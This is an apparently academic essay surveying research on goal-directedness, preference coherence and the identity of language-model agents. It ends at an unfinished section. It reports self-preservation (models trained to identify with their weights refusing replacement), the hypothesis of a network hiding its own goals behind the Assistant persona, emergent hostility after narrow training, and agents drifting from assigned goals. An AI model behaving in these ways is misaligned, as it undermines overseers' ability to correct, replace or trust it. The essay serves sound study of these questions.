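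In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for representations, goals and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text grid, with one token for each square, and asked it to reach a goal square. The model reasoned in writing and then moved one square up, down, left or right. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and their layouts ranged from open floors to mazes.

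The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as a competent agent would. It did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. They take this as evidence that it responded to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But the grids were already random, so a habit such as favouring the right-hand side would help on some grids and hurt on others, and the average score could stay the same after these changes.

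Their tests with keys are more revealing. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one, the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

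Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, this is a small case of a plan that doesn't fully serve the goal. But the effect was weak. Without the door, fewer than 3% of the model's moves were mistakes, and it reached the goal in 99% of runs. When two routes are equally short, choosing the one with a key also doesn't make the path longer.

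### Mistakes that make sense on the model's own map

A model can make a wrong move because its map of the grid is wrong. Suppose the goal is directly above the model, but the model represents it as one column further left. Moving left is then a mistake on the real grid but sensible given the model's map, just as it is sensible to look for tea in the cupboard where you wrongly believe it is kept.

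The researchers trained probes on the model's activations from just before it began to reason, to find out what map it had. The better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. The decoded maps were blurred, often showing the goal on several neighbouring squares, and showed walls poorly. Still, the most likely position of the goal in these maps was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

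On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its own decoded map. The decoded map explained 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, averaged over grid sizes. It explained a much larger share of these mistakes on open grids than in mazes.

| Density of walls | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that the decoded map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
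| 0 (open floor) | 100% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

These figures suggest that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than from the lack of a goal. But about 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so it explains the model's behaviour slightly better than the decoded map does. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which reduced each blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps did better than the real grid. This is weaker evidence if a move counts as optimal whenever it is optimal for any of the candidates, because almost any move may be optimal for one of ten.

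Some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. On an open grid, a map with the goal in a random place would make any given move look right almost half the time. The decoded maps are much more accurate than that random map, so chance should explain fewer of the mistakes. A comparison with equally blurred maps unrelated to the model would show how many mistakes chance explains.

### Reading the plan, and failing to change it

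Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. The decoder got the next move right 66% of the time using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% using activations recorded before. The earlier activations gave better predictions of the next five moves in a row, but the decoder still got all five right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time.

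Random guessing is a weak comparison because routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder could beat it using only that pattern. The decoder might also have computed the route itself from the positions of the model and the goal. The researchers tested this with larger decoders, which should be better at computing routes, but these did not consistently do better. So the activations probably contain some information about the coming moves, though little about moves more than a few steps ahead.

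If the model uses its internal map to plan, changing that map should change the move it chooses. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's activations for one grid with those for another in which they had moved the goal or the model. This had no effect when they replaced activations in only one layer at the end of the prompt, where the probes had read the map. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result is weak evidence that the model uses the map to plan.

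The map may still affect the model's moves even though the edits failed, because the model may store the same information in several places and can always use the grid in the prompt. But researchers did change moves by editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board and the Sokoban network's representation of its planned routes. It is still unknown whether the map that the probes found in GPT-OSS-20B causes the moves that fit it.

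### Goals that undo each other

Even if further experiments established that link, they would show only that the model can pursue one goal at a time. An assistant with two goals might book an expensive flight to save time, cancel it to save money, and then book it again. It would achieve nothing, although each step could follow from an accurate representation and a sound plan.

Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that this is a problem for realists but not for interpretationists. An interpretationist ascribes goals to make sense of a system's behaviour as a whole. If the assistant keeps undoing its own work, no set of goals makes good sense of what it does, so interpretationism already requires coherence. For a realist, an internal state can represent cheapness because of its own history or structure, whatever the system's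 other states represent. A system could therefore have any number of genuine goals that it never reconciles. Shea concludes that realists who want to say what an agent is must also require coherence.

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea gives the example of wanting both food and social status. He avoids gorging himself at a buffet because his friends would think less of him. To make progress on either goal, he has to weigh one against the other fairly consistently. If he turned down dinner to impress his friends and then ate the leftovers from their plates an hour later, he would lose both the dinner and their respect.

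Shea doesn't demand perfect consistency. He treats coherence as one of several respects in which a system can be more or less of an agent, and he thinks the need for it grows with a system's abilities. Pettit's robot has only one goal, keeping things upright, so it has little to reconcile. A system that can pursue many goals by many means can undermine its own efforts in far more ways, so it needs mechanisms that keep its priorities stable. Engineers might build these in or produce them through training.

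Coherence seems to affect whether a system counts as an agent with goals, as well as how successful it is. When we say that a system has a goal, we usually mean more than that it took one step towards something. If its next step regularly undoes the last, it becomes hard to say what it is trying to achieve. Single actions don't seem to require this coherence, since a person who climbs the stairs, changes her mind and comes down again has still acted twice.

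### Testing for a stable ranking

Preferences that form a cycle are one sign of unsteady priorities. Suppose a traveller prefers the morning train to the noon train, the noon train to the evening train, and the evening train to the morning train. If she starts with a morning ticket, she could pay a fee to switch to the evening train, another to switch to the noon train, and a third to get her morning ticket back.

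Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for cycles in the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, switching the order of the options. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and chose these numbers so that the following formula fitted the model's choices as well as possible:

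$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\big((m_x - m_y)\,/\,\sqrt{v_x + v_y}\,\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If $x$ has an average utility of 1, $y$ has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin flip. The larger models also tended to value a gamble at roughly the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

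This is good evidence that the models' answers have a consistent structure, but weaker evidence that the models have the steady priorities Shea asks for. Nearly all the data are statements about imaginary situations, and the answers had no consequences for the model or anyone else. A model that was good at judging which outcomes people generally consider better would also produce few cycles. This explanation fits the finding that the larger models' rankings resembled one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. They also trained probes that could predict an outcome's utility from activations, but those activations might represent what people value rather than what the model is disposed to pursue.

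### Rankings that depend on the question

*Utility Engineering* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison between countries, using a scale that included "no preference". GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, the model again favoured some countries over others.

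The two results are compatible if GPT-4o has slight preferences that appear only when it has to choose, as a person might when picking between two identical cups. But nobody would trade ten cups for one because of such a slight preference. The forced choices therefore seem to be poor evidence of what the model would do if it could also treat the lives as equal. Mazeika and colleagues might reply that the neutral answer is only what the model has learned to say about a sensitive subject. We can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

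Khan and colleagues also found that reversing the order of a scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. Mazeika and colleagues had run similar checks on GPT-4o and its smaller version and found that the rankings hardly changed across seven languages, different wordings and different labels. These findings disagree less than they seem to, because Mazeika and colleagues compared rankings averaged over many answers, and an average can stay the same while individual answers vary. That variation still matters for agency, because an agent acts on individual answers.

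Later studies suggest that the stability of models' preferences depends on the model and the details of the question. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models on choices between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. Describing the situation differently shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that phrasing questions as commands seems to make models more likely to choose whichever option comes first.

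Mazeika and colleagues explain order effects as a sign of indifference. A model that always answers "A", whichever outcome is listed first, may be indifferent and have no other way to express it. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain all the inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open models and found significant inconsistency even when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

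### One ranking or several?

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may follow several consistent rankings at different times. Suppose a model has three rankings of A, B and C and uses each of them a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

None of these contains a cycle, but overall the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

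To rule out a single ranking with random errors, Chawla and colleagues used a rule that such a ranking should obey if every item is subject to the same kind of error. If a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, then

$$P(A \text{ over } C) \ge \max\big(P(A \text{ over } B),\ P(B \text{ over } C)\big)$$

In the example, the left side is one third and the right side is two thirds. In nearly every test, the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain. This alone does not refute *Utility Engineering*, because its formula gives each outcome its own variance. An outcome with a very large variance wins about half the time against any opponent, which can break the rule without any cycle.

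Real cycles are harder to reconcile with a single ranking. GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the grid experiments, produced a cycle when asked whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues estimate that describing its answers to such dilemmas takes the equivalent of about four equally common rankings. For Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, one ranking was enough to describe its answers to the dilemmas, but its judgments of which jokes are funnier took about three.

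These rankings may reflect patchy knowledge or inconsistent rules of thumb, at least in part, rather than competing sets of values. The researchers also asked which of two American cities has more people, and it took nearly five rankings to describe the answers of one model, OLMo 3 7B. There is only one correct order of cities by population, so at least some of that variety must come from gaps in knowledge or inconsistent rules, not from a conflict of values.

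How this affects coherence depends on when a model changes its ranking. If the ranking changed only between conversations, the model could pursue a goal steadily within each one. If it changed at every choice, the model would behave like the assistant that keeps cancelling its own flights. Asking about each pair separately can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Stable enough to have desires?

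Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They are less worried that a model can only produce text, since much human action now happens through text. They find it suggestive that models adapt their strategies in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. An early version of ChatGPT made more generous offers if it had previously been the player who accepts or rejects. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they break a task into parts, carry out a plan and revise it when a test fails.

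One suggested reply to the problem of instability is that every conversation involves a different agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing a poem has no interest in chess. This fits the idea that a model keeps one ranking per conversation. It is less convincing when two conversations differ only in how someone phrased the same request, because a change as small as a comma would then produce an agent with different desires.

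The other reply is that the model has a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people for that reason. This could explain why a model agrees with opposite opinions in different conversations, but not why its answers change when someone reverses a scale, since the reversal gives no hint of what the user would like to hear. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They add that instability is a problem for realists too, because a state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another may not count as a belief.

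Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that language-model agents are not "normal" agents. An agent, they say, must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent over time and from one use to the next, and be consistent. They think that four features of language models make this doubtful:

- A model keeps no record of earlier exchanges unless someone includes them in its input.
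- The same input can produce different outputs.
- Small changes in wording can produce large changes in output.
- Everything reaches the model as tokens, and everything it does starts as tokens.

Developers add memory and tools to make up for this, but Perrier and Bennett argue that these don't solve the problem. A stored memory is only more text in the input, and the model's output may contradict it.

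Their first two points are less serious than they seem. The agent consists of the model and its accumulated text together, and that combination changes from step to step, even though the model alone keeps no record. Random variation matters only if it affects what the agent achieves, just as someone who takes a different route to work each day still has the goal of getting there. The last point shows that these systems are unusual, but people also know many things only through descriptions and still act on that knowledge. Sensitivity to wording is the real difficulty, because it can change which goal the system pursues, and in a long task the wording changes at every step.

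### People are inconsistent too

Human choices also depend on wording. Patients view an operation more favourably when a doctor says 90% of people survive it than when she says 10% die. Khan and colleagues based several of their tests on changes known to affect people's survey answers, such as changing the number of points on a scale. Shea says that substantial incoherence is normal in human action. If inconsistent answers were enough to rule out agency, humans would not count as agents either.

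Perrier and Bennett reply that a person remains the same person however anyone describes them. That is true, but it concerns identity more than coherence. A more relevant difference is that people face the consequences of their earlier choices. Someone who accepts two dinner invitations for the same evening will notice the clash and have to cancel one. A model that answers separate questions is not shown its other answers, so it has no occasion to reconcile them. Surveys are therefore an unfair test of whether it could do so. A fairer test would be a long task in which the agent's earlier steps stay in view.

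### Have newer models changed the picture?

In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave language-model agents a goal, such as maximising a company's profits, and then pressured them to pursue another, such as reducing its emissions. Every agent drifted from its original goal to some extent, although the more capable ones generally drifted less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most leading models now resist such pressure in a simulated stock market.

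When the researchers started the newer agents from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the newer agents often adopted the drift and didn't return to the goal they had been given. Some of them may have taken the record as evidence of what the user really wanted, as a new employee might learn a firm's priorities from a predecessor's files. But an agent that adopts whatever goal its record suggests will stay on its assigned goal only if the record is free of mistakes. Shea requires a mechanism that restores coherence after a disturbance, and these agents often seem to lack one.

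Longer tasks also give a model more chances to be inconsistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's errors into bias, where it goes wrong in the same way each time, and variance, where it goes wrong in different ways. Variance made up a larger share of the errors on questions that took more reasoning and actions. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would show mainly bias, so this pattern looks more like losing track of a task than pursuing a different one. Even so, Claude's port of the Bun program stayed consistent, though the compiler and tests helped by exposing conflicts.

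An agent can depart from its instructions and still be coherent. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents are much more likely to break an instruction that conflicts with a value such as privacy or security than one that supports it. An agent told to store customers' data without encryption might start encrypting it after a while, whereas one told to encrypt it would usually continue to do so. The first agent has drifted from its instructions. But if agents regularly put privacy before convenience, whichever their instructions favour, they are trading off goals in much the steady way that Shea requires.

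## Which part of an AI system would be the agent?

Whether an AI system has steady goals depends partly on what we count as the system, since conflicting answers in different conversations are inconsistent only if a single agent gave them. With people, we rarely doubt where one agent ends and another begins, because one body normally has one set of memories and one character. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses the term "individuation problem" for the question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind, if any do.

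### One ticket, five candidates

Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to buy a cinema ticket for Friday evening, for no more than £15. The agent saves the request in a file, searches for showings, writes a list of steps and starts on them. Meanwhile, the same model is writing letters and fixing programs for thousands of other people. Five things might be the agent in the philosophers' sense.

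| Candidate | Goal of getting the ticket | Information about the cinema | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored weights | Missing, apart from a general tendency to do what users ask | General knowledge of cinemas and booking sites | Missing, though the weights make planning possible |
| One running copy, on particular hardware | Present only while that machine handles this request, among other users' goals | General knowledge, and the text it is processing | Only the steps that this machine handles |
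| One conversation | The request, and the activations it produces | General knowledge and the search results | The list of steps, the written reasoning, and activations that anticipate what comes next |
| The character that the model plays | What a helpful assistant would want after this request | What the assistant would believe, given the text so far | What the assistant would intend to do next |
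| The whole language-model agent | The request in the file, which outlasts the conversation | General knowledge, search results and stored memories | The saved list of steps, and the program that keeps the loop going |

The weights are the same before and after the purchase, and nothing in them concerns this user or this Friday. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects the model as a candidate for the agent for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise. A model is an abstract function that nobody ever has to run, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The first reason is the weakest, since a file of weights on a disk is a concrete object. But the file does nothing until a computer runs it, and what it does then depends on the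 input text.

A computer running the model does things, but what it does matches the task poorly. One data centre may handle the search for a ticket and another the payment, and a single machine handles many conversations at once. If the machine were the agent, it would have many unrelated goals and would complete few of them.

Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a chain of running copies in which each hands the conversation so far to the next. The online essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world jointly keep track of the cart, yet the cart is real and the customer's books stay in it. On this view, the ticket buyer is the thread that continues through the whole conversation, wherever the calculations happen.

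Chalmers ascribes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to a thread. A system has these if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his remark that a system can easily have them, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some. So Chalmers tells us what would have the goal of buying the ticket, but he doesn't show that anything has it in a stronger sense.

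List gives a compatible answer when he discusses free will, which on his account requires agency. On his view, free will belongs to an AI system as a whole and not to the computer that implements it, just as it belongs to a person and not to the person's brain. This rules out the machine as the agent, but the conversation, the character and the whole language-model agent are all high-level systems of the kind List has in mind, so we need other grounds for choosing among them.

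### What lasts from one step to the next?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks users are under an illusion when they feel they are talking to one lasting partner. He compares a chatbot to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time. Even if every doctor gets a full transcript of earlier appointments, the patient doesn't have the same doctor throughout.

The comparison leaves out that successive copies of a model have the same weights. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that if the second doctor were a functional duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, the two would presumably be psychologically continuous.

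Beckmann and Butlin add that a conversation contains far richer connections than a transcript. For each token, the network's attention layers compute and store "keys", which indicate what kind of information the token offers, and "values", which contain that information. When the network processes a later token, it compares that token's "query" with the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at token 101 uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links, one for each attention head, layer and earlier position. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" as a rhyme before writing the line, these links carried the choice forward to the later words.

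When a conversation moves to another server, operators usually don't transfer the stored keys and values. The new server recomputes them from the transcript, and with the same weights the result is almost identical. Birch could therefore say that only the text is transferred, but with the weights, the new server can recover more from that text than a new doctor can from a patient's notes.

Some services send easy messages to one model and hard ones to another. The second model has to recompute everything with different weights, so it might write "habit" where the first was on course to write "rabbit". Chalmers thinks the thread continues after the switch, while Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over.

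Whether the new model can continue with the ticket purchase as planned depends on where the plan was stored. If the agent had written "pay for seat F7" in its list, the new model can carry out that step, but if the choice of seat existed only in the old model's activations, the new model has to choose again. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) suggests that an agent may keep its individual history when its model changes, although the new model may use the same information differently.

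### Is the model only playing a part?

If someone tells the assistant to behave like a reckless spender, it may ignore the £15 limit, even though the weights and the conversation are the same as before. Congdon uses such cases to argue, against Chalmers, that quasi-beliefs are of limited use if a single prompt can reverse them. One could also conclude that the beliefs and desires belong to the character.

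Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), proposed describing chatbots' behavior as role play. We can then say that the assistant wants a cheap seat, much as we say that Hamlet wants revenge, without ascribing the desire to the network. The closely related "simulators" account, named after a 2022 essay, treats the network as a generator of a vast range of characters. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan describes these characters as existing "in superposition", meaning that many of them fit the text so far and each new word rules some out. On a strict reading of this account, there may be no agent at all, because the network has no aims and the characters are too short-lived to have any.

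Shanahan doesn't go that far. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) explains that he meant to urge caution about words such as "belief", not to take a metaphysical position, and that less caution is needed as developers give systems more ways to perceive and act. He also thinks a longer lifetime and lasting memory could narrow the gap between role play and authentic desire. A ticket agent that keeps files for months has both to some extent.

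Keeling and Street argue that the characters have minds, but they start with a case that suggests the opposite. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons, she as a ruthless queen and he as a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire for order at court. But he can predict it just as well from what Roberta wants, which also helps him predict what she does when she stops playing to argue about the rules. Attributing minds only to the two players therefore explains the game better than attributing minds to their characters as well.

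They argue that a chatbot's character has no one like Roberta behind it. Several copies of a model, or several models, may produce the character's lines, and the network has no unified psychology apart from the character's. The best explanation of the conversation therefore includes the character's beliefs and desires, so an interpretationist should accept them as real.

This argument fails if the network has goals of its own. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a network learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". They leave open whether this account is complete. The network might be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. It might be an alien agent that plays the Assistant to hide its own goals. Or a simple mechanism might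 pick whichever character best serves a goal that none of the characters has. For instance, if developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to change character whenever a user seemed bored.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the text as if it were part of a data file. This counts against the view that the model's conversational persona is a mask worn by an underlying agent with its own goals, because outside conversations the model usually shows no more sign of having goals than it did before its later training.

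Another experiment by Marks and colleagues is harder to interpret. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant that the Assistant would solve a probability problem about dice, and tails meant that it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its later training, the same model typically gave the two sides about equal probability across many versions of the test. The network may have preferences of its own, or it may have learned that conversations in which the Assistant takes on a harmful task are rare. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the matter.

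### How stable is a trained character?

The Assistant lasts longer than most of the characters a model can play. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most along a dimension with teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other, and the Assistant was near the teachers. Marks and colleagues add that this dimension exists before the training that produces the Assistant, so the training seems to select a region that the network already has.

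Lu and colleagues found that certain conversations, such as emotional ones, could move a model out of that region, after which its behaviour became less like the Assistant's. Narrow training can have a larger effect. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, it gave violent advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models whose training prompts openly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues' account explains the latter result, because writing bad code on request doesn't indicate a bad character.

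Even internal states that look like desires depend on the character. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues on a pattern of activations that reflects how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary Assistant, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it is strong for phishing when the model plays an evil character. A realist looking for desires inside the model would therefore find different ones for different characters. This is good evidence against ascribing desires to the weights, but a conversation could still have them for as long as its character stays the same.

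Beckmann and Butlin therefore suggest two further candidates, which *This Is So Claude!* (2026) summarises. One is a stretch of a conversation in which the model keeps to a single character. If this is the agent, the reckless spender is a new agent that took over the purchase halfway through. The other is the collection of all such stretches, across all conversations, in which the same model plays the same character. That agent would be buying this ticket and writing the stranger's letter at the same time, with no information passing between the two tasks. It could have broad goals, such as being helpful, but it would be odd to say it was trying to get a seat for Friday.

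### A goal in a text file

If the cinema's website is down on Tuesday, the whole language-model agent can start a new conversation on Wednesday, read the request in its file and try again, which no single conversation could do. But philosophers disagree about whether a goal in a text file can be a desire.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who wrote *AI Wellbeing*, think it can. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* compare their case with Butlin's. Both sides discuss the simulated town where one character planned a Valentine's Day party. A program stored each character's goals and memories as English sentences and put the relevant ones into the prompt at every step.

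Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such a system has beliefs and desires on nearly every leading theory. The sentences have meanings and cause behaviour that fits them, as Fodor's theory requires. The system is disposed to act as a believer would, and an interpretationist can make sense of what it does. They think a critic who adds a further condition, such as consciousness, has to justify it.

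They accept that something has no mental states if somebody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This excludes marionettes and characters in novels. They think it also excludes Microsoft, unlike List and Pettit, who count organised groups as agents. It does not exclude language-model agents, because no designer decided on their particular outputs. It would exclude the Assistant if the network were an alien agent using the Assistant as a mask, since that agent's plans would explain all the Assistant's behaviour.

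Butlin agrees that the characters in the simulated town are agents and that they represent their goals. The characters can learn which actions serve those goals by storing memories and reflecting on them, while the model's weights stay fixed. This is a strong reason to treat the whole system as the agent, because the model alone would not retain what the characters had learned.

But Butlin doubts that representing a goal is enough for desire. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, although he sees no value in doing so. The man's state combines with his beliefs to cause fitting behaviour, yet it seems to give him no reason to turn on radios. Butlin therefore adds two conditions:

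- The process that selects actions must have the function of serving the system's goals. A network that has learned only to predict text may have the function of continuing it plausibly instead.
- The system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as when frustration leads someone to give up an ambition. In the simulated town, the designers fixed the goals, and the characters reflected only on their memories.

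Training by reward on agent tasks makes the first condition much easier to meet. A network trained only to predict text might continue the ticket request with a comic mistake, since people often write stories about things going wrong. When developers reward a model for completing thousands of different tasks, each with its goal stated in the prompt, training strengthens whatever in the network turns a stated goal into steps that achieve it. It is then reasonable to say that the network has the function of turning goals into such steps.

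The second condition is harder to meet. Someone could change "Friday" to "Saturday" in the file, and the agent might pursue the new goal. People often take on goals like this at work, but usually because they want something else, such as keeping their job. The ticket agent's counterpart to that other desire would be a trained tendency to do what users ask, which reward did help to shape. So if the agent has a desire, part of it may be in the weights, and the file may only specify what would satisfy it.

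Butlin's doubts matter more for whether these systems have interests than for whether they act. The man with the radios, for example, turns them on intentionally even though doing so seems pointless to him.

More training by reward might also produce goals that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues note that networks trained from scratch to play Go pursue goals without simulating anybody, and they expect scaling up later training would give language models more opportunity to do the same. However, they had not noticed the Assistant becoming a worse guide to models' behaviour during 2025, when developers substantially increased such training.

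### Copies, resets and parallel runs

Chalmers compares language models to the television series *Severance*, in which workers have one self at the office and another at home, with separate memories in the same body. Two conversations with one model similarly use the same weights but share no memories. Unlike the workers' two selves, they can run at the same time. Suppose two users ask their assistants, both running on the same model, to book the last seat on Friday. If each conversation is a separate agent, the two can compete for the seat, but if the weights are the agent, it is competing with itself.

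Copying is a problem even for the better candidates. Suppose an engineer copies the whole ticket agent, including its files, just after it has decided to pay for seat F7. Both copies have the record of choosing the seat and an equal claim to be the agent that chose it. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whatever causes it, and both copies have that.

Even if Parfit is right about survival, the copies have to coordinate as two people would. A person who intends, in Bratman's sense, to see the film can plan dinner around it, but a copy can't safely do so unless it knows what the other copy is doing, because both may try to pay.

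An engineer can also restore a version of the agent saved before the search, and it will search again as if for the first time. Deleting the agent's files removes the goal of buying the ticket but leaves the model's abilities intact. Deleting the weights from one server may make no difference, because other servers have copies. None of these events closely matches a person dying, or even forgetting something.

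Training can also change what a language model identifies as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained separate versions of five open models to identify "I" with their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that contained no preferences or decisions. When a maintainer proposed to replace the weights and delete every copy of the old ones, the versions that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Hao and Ho also asked about an identical copy running elsewhere, and about shutting down the current system and giving its work to a replacement.

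| What "I" referred to | Said the identical copy was itself | Accepted replacement by the identical copy | Accepted replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |

Versions that identified with their running process never said that the copy was themselves. The models were choosing in imaginary situations, and they may partly have been working out what followed from the definitions they had learned. But if a modest amount of training can change the answer this much, a system's use of "I" is poor evidence about which part of it is the agent. What a system identifies with may still affect what it does. Versions that identified with something that can exist in several places tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves when Hao and Ho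 gave them control over it.

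## Does agency require a body, reasons of one's own or consciousness?

Some philosophers think no part of an AI system could be an agent, even if it has representations, goals and plans that work together. Some of them say an agent must have a life to sustain. Others say it must have reasons of its own, thoughts whose meaning doesn't depend on us, or consciousness.

### A life to keep going

A bacterium that swims towards sugar presumably has no beliefs or plans, yet Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), treat it as a clear case of an agent. They set three conditions:

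- Individuality: the system itself must determine what belongs to it and what belongs to its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system must, at least sometimes, be the source of changes in how it interacts with its surroundings.
- Normativity: it must regulate those interactions by a norm that it generates itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A bacterium's chemical reactions build its membrane and the molecules that keep those reactions going. If the reactions stop, the bacterium falls apart. Sugar is therefore good for it and poison is bad for it, regardless of what anyone thinks, and it changes how its flagella rotate to reach more sugar. Other cases meet only some of the conditions.

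| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Serves a norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Being the source of an interaction doesn't mean supplying the energy for it. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it, and gravity pulls on a diver exactly as it pulls on someone who slips off the same cliff. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the difference with three equations, in which $S$ is the state of the system and $E$ the state of its environment:

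$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S, E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S, E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

$Q$ is the set of conditions under which the system and its environment interact, and $p$ is some part of that set. The first two equations treat the two alike. In the third, the system's own state changes some of the conditions during a period $T$. The diver changed them by jumping, and after that gravity caused the fall.

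Barandiaran and colleagues start their argument for individuality from artefacts. A clock is one thing, rather than a heap of parts, because people use it to tell the time. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, without end, so some systems must mark themselves off. That seems right, and it is why they would deny that an observer is free to draw a living thing's boundary anywhere. But the argument shows only that some individuals need no observer, not that a robot whose boundary we drew can't act.

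The conditions exclude Pettit's bottle-lifting robot and DQN, since Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system optimising an externally fixed function shouldn't serve as a model of agency. Life is sufficient for agency on this account but not necessary, and a network of habits that keeps itself going could also generate norms.

### Where language models fall short

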